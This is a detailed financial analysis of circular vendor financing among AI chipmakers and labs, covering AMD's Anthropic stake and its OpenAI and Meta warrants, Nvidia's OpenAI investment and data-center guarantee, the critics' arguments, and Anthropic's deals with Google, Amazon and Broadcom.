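Under US accounting rules, an investor with significant influence over a company, which usually means at least 20% of the votes, reports its share of that company's profits and losses. AMD is far below that level. An investor with a small stake in a listed company instead revalues the stake at the market price at the end of each quarter and includes the gain or loss in its net profit, even if it has sold nothing.

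Anthropic's listing makes AMD's profit more volatile, because an investor can usually keep shares in a private company on its books at cost until a new funding round sets a different price or there are signs that they have lost value. Class N shares do not trade on Nasdaq, but they generally convert into listed shares when sold, so AMD will probably value them at or close to the listed price.

AMD holds 30.1 million shares, so it gains or loses about $301 million before tax for every $10 move in Anthropic's share price. If the price were $121.04 when AMD's fourth quarter ends on December 26, AMD would report a pre-tax gain of about $1.15 billion. That equals 47% of its third-quarter net profit, although tax would reduce the gain. At $73.85, AMD would report a loss of $276 million.

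In later quarters, AMD measures its gain or loss from the share price at the end of the previous quarter, not the $83 it paid. If Anthropic's shares ended December at $121.04 and March at $100, AMD would report a loss of about $634 million for the first quarter of 2027, even though the shares would still be worth well more than it paid.

In the second quarter of 2026, before it owned any Anthropic shares, AMD recorded $483 million of net gains on long-term investments, about 19% of its pre-tax profit. It left these gains out of its "non-GAAP" profit, an adjusted figure that companies publish beside the official one and that many analysts follow. If AMD treats its Anthropic shares the same way, changes in their value will affect its official net profit but not the adjusted one.

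Gains on AMD's Anthropic stock will not appear in revenue or operating income, because AMD records investment gains separately from the results of selling chips. Revenue and operating income are therefore a better guide to its chip business than net profit. If Anthropic's stock went up, AMD's net profit could jump in a quarter when it sold no more chips than before.

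## AMD's share warrants for OpenAI and Meta

In its two larger AI deals, AMD gave the customer the right to buy AMD shares instead of investing in the customer. OpenAI announced in October 2025, and Meta in February 2026, plans to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs each, three times the size of Anthropic's order. Each received a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent apiece. AMD had 1.62 billion shares outstanding when it signed with OpenAI, according to RTÉ, so each warrant covers about 10% of the company.

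If OpenAI and Meta exercised their warrants in full, they would pay a total of $3.2 million for about 16% of AMD, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). A shareholder who previously owned 1% of AMD would then own about 0.84%.

### How the customers earn the shares

Each customer earns its right to the shares in stages, called tranches, as it meets certain conditions. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), OpenAI's first tranche vests after AMD has delivered one gigawatt of MI450 chips, and OpenAI can earn all 160 million shares only by buying 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach a series of targets, ending at $600 for the last tranche. OpenAI must also meet technical and commercial conditions before it can turn vested rights into shares. AMD redacted the detailed schedule, so outsiders can't tell how many shares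 come with each gigawatt. Any rights OpenAI has not earned by October 5, 2030 lapse.

Meta's terms are almost the same as OpenAI's. AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the same number of shares, one-cent price and top share-price target of $600. Meta's first tranche vests when AMD ships the first gigawatt, and the warrant runs until February 2031.

OpenAI and Meta each made a binding commitment to buy the first of their six gigawatts. AMD disclosed no such commitment for the other five, so only 2 of the 12 announced gigawatts are firm orders. At the $10 billion per gigawatt reported for Meta, those 2 gigawatts are worth $20 billion.

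The customers don't have to buy the chips themselves. If a cloud company is an authorized purchaser under the agreement, it could pay AMD for chips that it then rents to OpenAI, and OpenAI would earn AMD shares on the sale. Because one company would pay for the chips and another would get the shares, the real price would be even harder for outsiders to work out.

No shares had vested by September 26, 2026, according to International Business Times, which cites AMD's quarterly filing. AMD began shipping MI450 chips only that quarter. It expects about $17 billion of revenue from all its products in the fourth quarter, much of it from ordinary processors. Since a gigawatt costs at least $10 billion, neither customer is likely to have received a full gigawatt by the end of 2026.

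### Who pays for the help

AMD spends no cash on the warrants and takes no stake in the customer. ABI Research contrasts this with Nvidia's "circular" deals, in which Nvidia takes a stake in a company that buys its chips. AMD's later purchase of Anthropic stock is closer to Nvidia's approach.

OpenAI could still sell the AMD shares it earns under the warrant, subject to some limits, and spend the proceeds on the next gigawatt of chips. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost through dilution. OpenAI could not fund the first gigawatt this way, because no shares vest until AMD has delivered it. Meta has a large and profitable advertising business, so its warrant is mainly a discount.

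AMD said in 2025 that it issued the OpenAI warrant "to further align strategic interests," and it used the same phrase for the Meta warrant. The OpenAI contract more plainly describes the warrant as "a material inducement" to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases. AMD and OpenAI also agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount on their US tax returns.

This arrangement is circular in its own way. A big order from OpenAI may raise AMD's share price, which makes the warrant worth more and gives OpenAI more to spend on chips. If AMD's shares fall, the effect reverses, and OpenAI could miss a price target and get no shares for chips it had already bought.

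### What one warrant is worth

AMD's shares closed at $164.67 on the last trading day before the OpenAI deal, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake*. By November 3, 2026, they were at about $484. The table values OpenAI's 160 million shares at these and other prices, and shows each value as a percentage of a $100 billion order. AMD expected the OpenAI agreement to bring in well over $100 billion, so the percentages are high estimates.

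| Date | AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | As a share of a $100 billion order |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2025 (last close before the deal) | $164.67 | $26.3 billion | 26% |
| October 30, 2026 | $504.80 | $80.8 billion | 81% |
| November 2, 2026 | $466.84 | $74.7 billion | 75% |
| November 3, 2026 | about $484 | $77.4 billion | 77% |
| When AMD reaches the last target | $600 | $96.0 billion | 96% |

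The value of the package almost tripled in 13 months, although OpenAI had not ordered any more chips. Every $10 rise in AMD's share price adds $1.6 billion to the package's value. The package lost about $6 billion between October 30 and November 2, based on share prices from EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026).

OpenAI could not collect the full $77.4 billion at a share price of $484, because the last tranche does not vest until AMD's stock reaches $600. If the stock reaches $600 and OpenAI meets every other condition, the shares would be worth $96 billion, almost enough to cover a $100 billion chip order.

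The same could happen with Meta. The market commentary *Story Stocks* put Meta's order at $60–100 billion over five years. At $600 a share, Meta's warrant would be worth nearly as much as the chips if the order is $100 billion, and 60% more if it is $60 billion. The higher estimate is more plausible. MarketBeat reports that AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts in February that Meta's order would bring in "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt." The lower estimate works out to $10 billion per gigawatt, which barely fits that description.

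The warrants are a better bargain for AMD than they sound, because its shareholders give up the most when they have gained the most. The share price's rise from $164.67 to $484 added about $517 billion to the market value of AMD's 1.62 billion shares, while the two warrants were together worth about $155 billion at the later price. A guarantee, by contrast, costs AMD the most in bad times.

The strength of that defense depends on how much of the rise in AMD's share price the deals caused. AMD's shares rose more than 9% before the market opened on the day of the Meta announcement, according to Fortune (2026). Investors knew about the dilution by then, so they seem to have thought the order was worth more than the shares AMD was giving up. But much of the later rise probably came from general demand for AI chips, which AMD might have benefited from without the deals. AMD's management said in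 November 2026 that demand exceeded supply, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). If AMD could have sold the same chips to someone else at full price, the warrants were expensive, though AMD had no way of knowing that in October 2025.

### How each kind of deal affects revenue

Under US accounting rules, a company that gives a customer cash or shares must subtract their value from its revenue, unless it gets something separate of at least equal value in return. AMD gets only the chip order in return for a warrant, so the warrant counts as a price cut. When AMD buys a customer's shares, it gets an asset, so only the amount it pays above a fair price reduces its revenue.

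Suppose a customer buys $10 billion of chips and AMD provides $1 billion of help.

| What AMD does | Reported revenue | Cash received minus cash paid to the customer | Customer shares AMD holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the customer warrants worth $1 billion | $9 billion | $10 billion | None |
| Pays $1 billion for customer shares worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Pays $1 billion for customer shares worth $800 million | $9.8 billion | $9 billion | $800 million |

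AMD would spread the deduction over its deliveries. If the customer with the warrants took a tenth of the chips in one quarter, AMD would invoice $1 billion and report $900 million of revenue.

The warrants give AMD the most cash and the least revenue, so they are a poor tool for inflating sales, which is the usual complaint about circular financing. That complaint applies better to share purchases. If the customer later failed, the $1 billion of shares in the second row would become worthless, but AMD would record that as an investment loss and its past revenue would still be $10 billion.

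AMD's purchase of Anthropic stock in November belongs in the second row because AMD paid the same price as the public. The purchase should have little or no effect on AMD's revenue from selling chips to Anthropic. Under the same rule, AMD's payments for Claude do not reduce its revenue as long as it pays a normal price for a service it really uses.

The deduction for warrants normally depends on their estimated value on the day the company grants them. For OpenAI's warrants, that estimate can hardly have been more than the $26.3 billion in the first row of the earlier table, and was probably much less, because AMD's share price had to more than triple before the last tranche could vest. AMD's revenue from OpenAI may therefore fall by much less than the shares turn out to be worth. There is a reasonable case for this accounting, because neither company knew in 2025 how far the shares would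 rise, and the gain since then resembles an investment profit for OpenAI. But AMD's shareholders face the same dilution whatever the shares were worth on the day of signing.

If a company has to revalue its warrants later, it records the change in its income statement but not in revenue. AMD's first charge for the warrants, $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, seems to have been of this kind, since International Business Times describes it as a revaluation. The charge came to 66 cents a share, which accounts for roughly the whole gap between AMD's official earnings of $1.46 a share and its adjusted earnings of $2.09.

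The accounting was one of the main topics of AMD's earnings call on November 3, according to Eastmoney. Eastmoney describes the charge as a large noncash adjustment to the warrants' fair value, which lowers AMD's official profit but does not affect its non-GAAP results or free cash flow.

That is correct in that AMD paid no cash, but the adjusted profit leaves out a real cost to shareholders. To cancel the dilution from one full package, AMD would have to buy back 160 million shares. At $484 each, that would cost $77.4 billion, about six times the cash and short-term investments it had in June.

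The charges could also become much larger. If AMD had to revalue all 320 million shares at the market price, a $10 rise in its stock would reduce its reported profit through a $3.2 billion charge, which is more than its net profit for the third quarter. It is unclear how much of the two packages AMD has to revalue this way.

### Why AMD bought Anthropic's shares instead

AMD did not explain in its July release on the Anthropic deal why it chose to buy stock instead of issuing a third warrant. The explanations below are inferences from the terms and from what analysts wrote about the first two deals.

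AMD probably had a stronger bargaining position by July 2026. When it signed with OpenAI, it needed a famous customer to show that its chips could compete with Nvidia's in very large installations. ABI Research calls OpenAI and Meta "lighthouse" customers and thinks AMD also wanted their advice on its software and future products. A third such customer would have been worth less to AMD than the first. AMD was also growing fast, with data center revenue nearly doubling to $8.5 billion in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

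At the rate AMD gave OpenAI and Meta, an order of 2 gigawatts would have earned Anthropic about 53 million AMD shares, worth $25.8 billion at the November 3 price. Instead, AMD agreed to pay up to $5 billion for Anthropic shares, and the ones it has bought so far were worth about what it paid. Anthropic may have made up part of the difference through a lower chip price.

Anthropic also seems to have needed less persuading to use AMD's chips. It was already using older ones, and on the November call AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said it was among the customers that had their first Helios racks running, according to Eastmoney's transcript. That was before AMD had bought any Anthropic stock and before the main installation planned for 2027. Su added that one Anthropic engineer, using Claude, had got the company's latest model working on AMD's previous chips in a weekend. Adapting software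 used to be a major obstacle to leaving Nvidia, and a customer that can do it in a weekend has less reason to demand warrants for a tenth of AMD as compensation.

Dilution is another likely reason. *Story Stocks* raised it as a concern about the Meta deal, along with the effect on AMD's profit margins. A third warrant for 160 million shares would have brought the total to 480 million, or about 23% of AMD's shares after they were all issued. Even a smaller warrant for 53 million shares would have raised the three customers' combined stake to almost 19%. Buying Anthropic stock avoids dilution but uses cash and exposes AMD to a fall in Anthropic's share price.

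AMD may also have liked the accounting, since buying shares at a fair price does not reduce its reported revenue. This was probably a minor consideration, because AMD had already accepted deductions from revenue on two much larger orders, and its investors can read about the warrants in its filings.

Anthropic also had reasons to prefer the arrangement. It was a few months from a public offering, so selling some shares to a supplier at the market price cost it very little. A warrant would have been worth more, but Anthropic would have had to wait for AMD to deliver the chips and for AMD's share price to reach its targets.

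AMD's lease guarantees also support the bargaining explanation, since AMD sometimes receives warrants in return for a guarantee rather than issuing its own. The unnamed partners presumably need AMD's credit, so they lack the leverage to ask for its shares. They may include some of the smaller cloud companies that buy AMD's chips, such as Vultr or Tensorwave, but AMD has not confirmed this.

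## Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

AMD's deal with Anthropic resembles a deal twenty times its size that Nvidia and OpenAI announced ten months earlier. On September 22, 2025, Nvidia (2025) announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. The plan helped make "circular" financing a common criticism of the AI industry. The companies never carried out the plan in that form. Instead, Nvidia agreed to buy $30 billion of OpenAI's shares and later guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations on a data center that OpenAI will rent.

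### The letter of intent

The companies signed a letter of intent, which usually records a plan and leaves the binding terms to a later contract. Nvidia would invest "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed," starting with a gigawatt of its Vera Rubin systems in the second half of 2026. If the installments were equal, Nvidia would invest $10 billion per gigawatt.

On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company's revenue from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin equipment was about $40 billion. At that price, OpenAI would pay $40 billion for the first gigawatt and receive $10 billion from Nvidia, which it could spend on the second. After ten gigawatts, Nvidia would have sold $400 billion of equipment and invested $100 billion in OpenAI in exchange for shares.

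The sum was large for both companies. Nvidia earned a net profit of $117.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, so it was offering one customer most of a year's profit. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, far too little to pay for 10 gigawatts, and Nvidia's investment would have been a large part of the money it had available to spend.

Kress said in December 2025 that the companies still had not signed a final agreement, Fortune (2025) reported, though investors tended to treat the plan as settled. At the end of January 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that the $100 billion had never been a commitment and that Nvidia would consider each of OpenAI's funding rounds as it came.

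### The $30 billion that replaced it

OpenAI announced in February 2026 that Nvidia would invest $30 billion in a funding round alongside Amazon and SoftBank. Huang told a Morgan Stanley conference in March that the agreement was final. He thought Nvidia would probably never invest the full $100 billion, because OpenAI was likely to go public.

OpenAI closed the funding round at the end of March, before Nvidia had paid the whole $30 billion. In the three months to April 26, Nvidia spent $18.6 billion on shares in all private companies combined. It added another $13.1 billion of such holdings in the following quarter, according to its quarterly filing (Nvidia (2026)).

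In August, Kress told analysts that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs. Its stake in Anthropic accounts for up to $10 billion of that, so Nvidia had probably paid OpenAI most or all of the $30 billion. A last installment may still have been unpaid, since Nvidia had $25 billion of equity commitments left in July and did not list them by company.

According to press reports in February, the $30 billion did not depend on deployment milestones. The investment was still linked to chip purchases, but more loosely than before. OpenAI announced it together with plans to use 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI expected to spend much of the new money on Nvidia's hardware.

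The change also let OpenAI receive the money before installing chips and spend it on anything, including AMD's chips. Under the letter, it would have had to install chips before receiving each part of the money. AMD's early payment to Anthropic in November had the same effect on a smaller scale. A critic of circular financing might prefer the new contract because it doesn't require OpenAI to buy chips, or dislike it because OpenAI now gets the cash before the order is filled.

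OpenAI is also designing its own chip, called Jalapeño. On the August call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked why Nvidia would fund labs that were developing competing products. Huang replied that he was fully confident the labs would keep using Nvidia's systems for a long time. He called the labs once-in-a-generation investments and said his only regret was not investing more and sooner. That answer fits an investor who expects the shares to rise, but it doesn't rule out that Nvidia also invests to keep the labs as customers.

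### How the scale compares with AMD's deal

Kress said in August that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. She valued a gigawatt at $25 billion for the Blackwell generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The mix of the two generations is unknown, so the table gives a range for the current deal.

| | Nvidia and OpenAI, 2025 letter | Nvidia and OpenAI, 2026 investment | AMD and Anthropic |
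|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's investment | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion | Up to $5 billion |
| Quantity of chips | 10 gigawatts | About 12 gigawatts | Up to 2 gigawatts |
| Estimated price of the chips | $400 billion | $300–480 billion | $20–33 billion |
| Investment as a share of the price | 25% | 6–10% | 15–25% |
| Investment as a share of the supplier's yearly free cash flow | 51% | 15% | 61% |

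The last row uses each company's recent free cash flow, annualized. Nvidia generated $48.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026, or $194 billion a year, and AMD generated $4.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or $8.2 billion a year. Nvidia's rate is somewhat high because the company built up about $8 billion of unpaid taxes that quarter. Subtracting those taxes from the quarter's cash flow would raise Nvidia's percentage from 15% to about 18%.

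AMD's $5 billion investment is therefore larger than Nvidia's $30 billion investment relative to both the expected sale and the supplier's cash flow. The difference relative to cash flow is due to AMD's size, since Nvidia generates more than twenty times as much cash. AMD will spread its payments over more than one year, so it will not use 61% of a year's cash flow at once.

Relative to the size of the sale, the investment in Nvidia's original letter looks much like AMD's investment in Anthropic. Nvidia's deal was far more worrying because OpenAI was committing to far more than it could pay for, while Anthropic could afford AMD's chips without AMD's help.

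The comparison also leaves out guarantees. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI is more than three times as large as its investment in the company, while AMD had probably not signed a guarantee for Anthropic by early August.

### The guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data center

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was discussing $250 billion of guarantees for a 10-gigawatt data center project in southern Ohio. The project would cost more than $500 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), whose headline gives the guarantees in Singapore dollars. The project would be OpenAI's first step toward controlling its own computers instead of renting them from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Nvidia was also considering $350 billion of financing for the chips, according to Constantin's *Nvidia in talks to guarantee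 $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (2026).

The talks led to a smaller agreement, which Nvidia (2026) announced on August 17. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Nvidia provides credit support for the land, the power supply and the building without its computers. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's systems. Nvidia is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, joining SoftBank and OpenAI as a shareholder.

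The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts and is capped at $105 billion. In a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research, Kress said it takes effect in phases as conditions are met, including the completion of each building. Nvidia expects the first phase to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. Its exposure then falls as OpenAI pays rent.

The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes the contract as a "residual value guaranty." In such a contract, the guarantor usually promises that a property will be worth at least a stated amount at the end of a lease. If the term is accurate, Nvidia may lose money if the site is worth too little in the future, as well as if OpenAI fails to pay.

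Nvidia cut its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, as Patrizio reported in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (2026). Part of that reduction may only be a delay, because Nvidia has an option to support the remaining 3.75 of the 8 gigawatts OpenAI is to use at the site. Exercising that option at the same rate per gigawatt would add about $93 billion, for a total of about $198 billion.

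Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). The most it could owe under them had risen from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion. In November Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned, said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026).

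At $40 billion per gigawatt, the first 4.25 gigawatts could hold $170 billion of Nvidia equipment. The guarantee's $105 billion ceiling equals 62% of that, but it isn't a 62% discount, because Nvidia pays only if something goes wrong. OpenAI benefits mainly through cheaper rent or borrowing. For example, a hypothetical one-percentage-point cut in interest on the full $105 billion would save about $1 billion a year at first.

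The guarantee does not pay for the chips. To fund them, Nvidia has recruited six large investment firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for the AI labs' infrastructure. Nvidia has not said how much of this will go to the Ohio site. If outside investors lend against the chips without a guarantee, they take a risk that Nvidia would bear in ordinary vendor financing.

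### What the critics allege

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, posted a chart on X of deals among Nvidia, OpenAI and other AI companies. He wrote that people would one day see it as a picture of "fraud, not a flywheel," and accused every company on it of suspicious revenue recognition. He also wrote that "true end demand is ridiculously small" and that "almost all customers are funded by their dealers."

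Burry's post mixes the allegation that Nvidia's revenue is inflated with the allegation that its customers are weak. He would need an example of a sham sale, such as one without a delivery, to show that the revenue was fraudulent, and the post gives none.

His claim about "almost all customers" is too strong. In the quarter to July 2026, $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies. Amazon and Microsoft do not need Nvidia's money to buy chips. But they rent some of those chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, so part of this revenue also depends on the labs' ability to pay.

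Burry separately criticized how the big cloud companies handle depreciation, the practice of spreading the cost of equipment over the years it remains useful. He argued that they overestimate how long their chips will last, which would understate their yearly costs and inflate their profits. This would not change Nvidia's own revenue, but these customers may later cut their orders if they have overestimated their profits.

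Jim Chanos, a short seller known for his early warnings about Enron, responded to AMD's October 2025 deal with OpenAI by saying he found it odd that "the sellers keep subsidizing the buyers" when demand for computing was supposedly infinite. In November he complained that Nvidia was putting money into loss-making companies so that they would order its chips.

Chanos's point holds even if the accounting is accurate. The seller of a scarce product can normally demand full payment and choose the customers with the best credit, so financial help from the seller suggests that some buyers could not pay the full price alone. But sellers may also offer help because they are competing with each other. AMD's warrants gave OpenAI a reason to use AMD's chips when Nvidia's were available, and OpenAI might have bought just as much computing capacity without the warrants.

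The most extensive tally of Nvidia's credit risk, the danger that customers or partners will fail to pay, is by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026). He counts $581 billion of supply commitments, guarantees, leases and equity in AI startups and cloud companies. That total overstates the credit risk because much of it is money Nvidia owes its own suppliers for parts. Tunguz also notes that Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the quarter to July, up from 45 in the previous quarter. At Nvidia's rate of sales, the additional 15 days amount to about $16 billion of extra credit to customers.

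Nvidia discloses these obligations in the notes to its accounts, but the risk is easy to miss on the balance sheet. In July Nvidia had $3.5 billion of older lease guarantees for AI cloud companies, and it considered their fair value insignificant. AMD accounts for its guarantees in much the same way.

### What Nvidia's reply answers

In November 2025 Nvidia sent analysts a seven-page note rejecting Burry's criticisms and comparisons with Enron, WorldCom and Lucent. It denied using off-balance-sheet companies to hide debt or inflate revenue, and said its customers paid in 53 days on average. It had invested $3.7 billion in other companies in the latest quarter (7% of revenue) and $4.7 billion in the first nine months of the fiscal year (3%). Those companies raised most of their money from other investors.

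The note is a good answer to the charge of fraud. Prompt payment is hard to fake for long, and investments equal to 3% of revenue could not have produced most of Nvidia's sales. Burry responded that he had never compared Nvidia to Enron and the right comparison was Cisco. Cisco sold real networking equipment during the internet boom, but its sales and share price fell sharply when its customers stopped building. The note's figures on payment and investment do not show whether Nvidia's customers are building too much.

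The 3% figure is also out of date. Nvidia added a net $31.0 billion to its holdings in private companies in the six months to July 2026, the first half of its 2027 fiscal year. That equaled 17% of its $177.8 billion revenue for the period. Investments of this size still could not account for most of Nvidia's sales, but the argument that they are too small to matter has become much weaker.

Nvidia's investments also affect its profit. It recorded $23.7 billion of gains on shares in that half-year, about 17% of its pre-tax profit. Concerns about inflated results are better founded for profit than for revenue, since some of those gains reflect the rising valuations of Nvidia's own customers. Operating income excludes the gains, as it does at AMD.

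Kress raised the subject herself on the August call, acknowledging that "some will call this circular financing" but saying Nvidia saw it differently. She argued that the labs' demand is growing faster than their balance sheets and credit can support because they lack the long record and high credit rating that infrastructure lenders want. She added that Nvidia's risk is limited because its systems can be redeployed to other customers.

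Kress partly conceded Chanos's point by agreeing that the labs cannot finance all this infrastructure alone, but she attributed that to their youth and denied that they lack paying customers. The labs' fast revenue growth supports her. But lenders usually charge young companies more because they are more likely to default, and Nvidia's guarantee moves that risk from the lenders to Nvidia without making OpenAI more likely to pay its rent.

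The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* presents Kress's remark on the call that "we're not making loans" as part of her answer on circular financing, but in the transcript she was describing Nvidia's arrangements with smaller cloud companies. Nvidia promises to pay for part of such a company's capacity and receives a share of the rent the company earns above that minimum. The OpenAI guarantee isn't a loan either, but a guarantor can lose as much as a lender if the tenant fails.

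She described the nearly $50 billion invested in labs as a small fraction of Nvidia's expected free cash flow "over the same period," but did not define the period. At the April quarter's rate, the investment is about a quarter of one year's free cash flow. Nvidia can afford that, but it is a small fraction only if she meant a period of several years.

She said that labs for which Nvidia expects to use its balance sheet will provide roughly a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. If revenue in the last quarter of fiscal 2027 only matches the third quarter's, and annual revenue then grows by 70% as Nvidia forecasts, a quarter of the business would be about $174 billion. A quarter is far less than Burry's "almost all customers," but that much revenue would still matter to investors if the labs ran short of money.

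Nvidia's best defense against the charge of inflated sales is its shortage of chips. Huang said that demand was well above what Nvidia could supply, and Kress expected customers' orders to support growth of 100% if there were enough parts. If they are right, other customers would buy any chips that OpenAI did not, so supporting OpenAI adds little to Nvidia's current revenue. But Nvidia said only that supply would remain a bottleneck through fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028. The first part of the Ohio guarantee takes effect in the following fiscal year, when Nvidia may find it harder to replace a customer that cannot pay.

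## Anthropic's other suppliers as shareholders and lenders

In November 2025, eight months before the AMD deal, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft buys Nvidia chips for Azure, so some of Nvidia's investment could return to Nvidia through Microsoft.

Google, Amazon and Broadcom made agreements with Anthropic in March and April 2026. By July, AMD was offering money to Anthropic, whose other main suppliers had already done so, and AMD may have felt it had to match them.

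The Azure commitment has grown by more than half since the original agreement. Anthropic reported a minimum commitment of $44.9 billion in its October filing and $47.2 billion, through June 2033, in its final prospectus, according to Cape Fear Advisors. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) dates the contract to November 2025, so it is probably an enlarged version of the original agreement. Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver, which could matter because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

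### Google's and Amazon's agreements

Zinner reports that in March 2026 Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request through December 2030. Anthropic can draw the additional money only if it meets conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies and its revenue over the previous twelve months reaches set targets. If revenue falls short, Google can defer the payments that depend on it.

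Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract, so outsiders can't check how demanding they are.

The revenue condition protects Google from having to invest more in a customer whose sales are weak. It also means Anthropic may not get the money when its sales are weak, which is when the money would be most useful.

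Amazon followed in April, buying about $5.0 billion of the same preferred shares and offering up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion. Each step depends on milestones for computing capacity, much as AMD's payments depend on the deployment of its chips. Anthropic would therefore get the money around when it had to start paying for the new capacity. It had used none of the $15 billion by the end of July, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's quarterly report that the offer expires thirty months after Anthropic's stock market listing, which means about May 2029.

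Anthropic's obligations to Google and Amazon are several times larger than their 2026 investments in it. It must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, up from the $114.5 billion in its October filing, and at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can end either contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach.

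Anthropic also expects to pay $125–150 billion for additional capacity on Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. Google is only one of the companies supplying that capacity, and the amount depends on prices and deliveries, so Anthropic leaves this spending out of its table of commitments.

Spread evenly over the contracts, the minimums come to about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts these at about 4% of the annual revenue of Google's parent, Alphabet, and 1.5% of Amazon's. Neither company needs Anthropic's orders to maintain its current sales. The orders matter more for growth, since Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon is about 19% of the cloud services Amazon's customers have contracted for but not yet received.

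Google, Amazon and Microsoft also help Anthropic sell Claude through their cloud businesses. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from purchases through cloud marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). Most of that money presumably comes from other companies, whose purchases the marketplaces pass on. But the three cloud companies also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products, so some of the money they receive from Anthropic returns to it as revenue.

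### Amazon's old notes and the ownership caps

Amazon's interest-free loans to Anthropic work mainly like shares. Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8.0 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. The $6.2 billion still outstanding at the time of the public offering converts into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Those shares were worth $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83, so Amazon has no reason to want cash repayment.

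If Anthropic had to repay the notes, Amazon could withhold payments it owed Anthropic under their commercial contracts. Amazon would then recover part of the loan even if Anthropic was short of cash, a protection that ordinary shareholders don't have.

Amazon could not convert all the notes at the offering because its agreement limits its ownership of Anthropic to 12%. About 293 million shares converted, and the other 1.55 billion will convert as the cap allows. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%. Amazon has chosen to keep its cap, but either company can waive its own, so the caps do little to protect Anthropic from an investor that wants a larger stake.

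After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the outstanding shares and Google 13.4%. Amazon's stake is above its cap, so the cap must either use a broader share count or exempt some of Amazon's shares. Cape Fear Advisors notes that the prospectus's list of principal shareholders omits both companies because it covers only voting stock and they hold non-voting Class N shares. Alphabet's 2026 filings refer to Anthropic only as "a private company."

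At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and preferred shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with it over ten years. Amazon also has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity out of that revenue. It therefore has much more to gain from Anthropic's share price than from its orders. AMD has more to gain from Anthropic's orders, since its maximum investment is much smaller than the likely chip order.

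The notes also distort Anthropic's reported results. Anthropic has to revalue them as its own worth rises, and it recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion for this in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon recorded a gain of $50.5 billion on its Anthropic preferred shares in the second quarter alone.

### Broadcom's offer to lend the rent

Broadcom designs custom chips for other companies and works with Google on its tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google uses and supplies to Anthropic. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Verdict reported that Broadcom said at the time that Anthropic's use of the capacity would depend on its continued commercial performance.

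Anthropic has since disclosed that it will lease equipment from Broadcom for about $125.2 billion over five years, an average of about $6.3 billion a quarter. Under a separate contract, Broadcom has agreed to accept notes as payment for up to $42 billion of that rent, which is nearly seven quarters' worth at the average rate.

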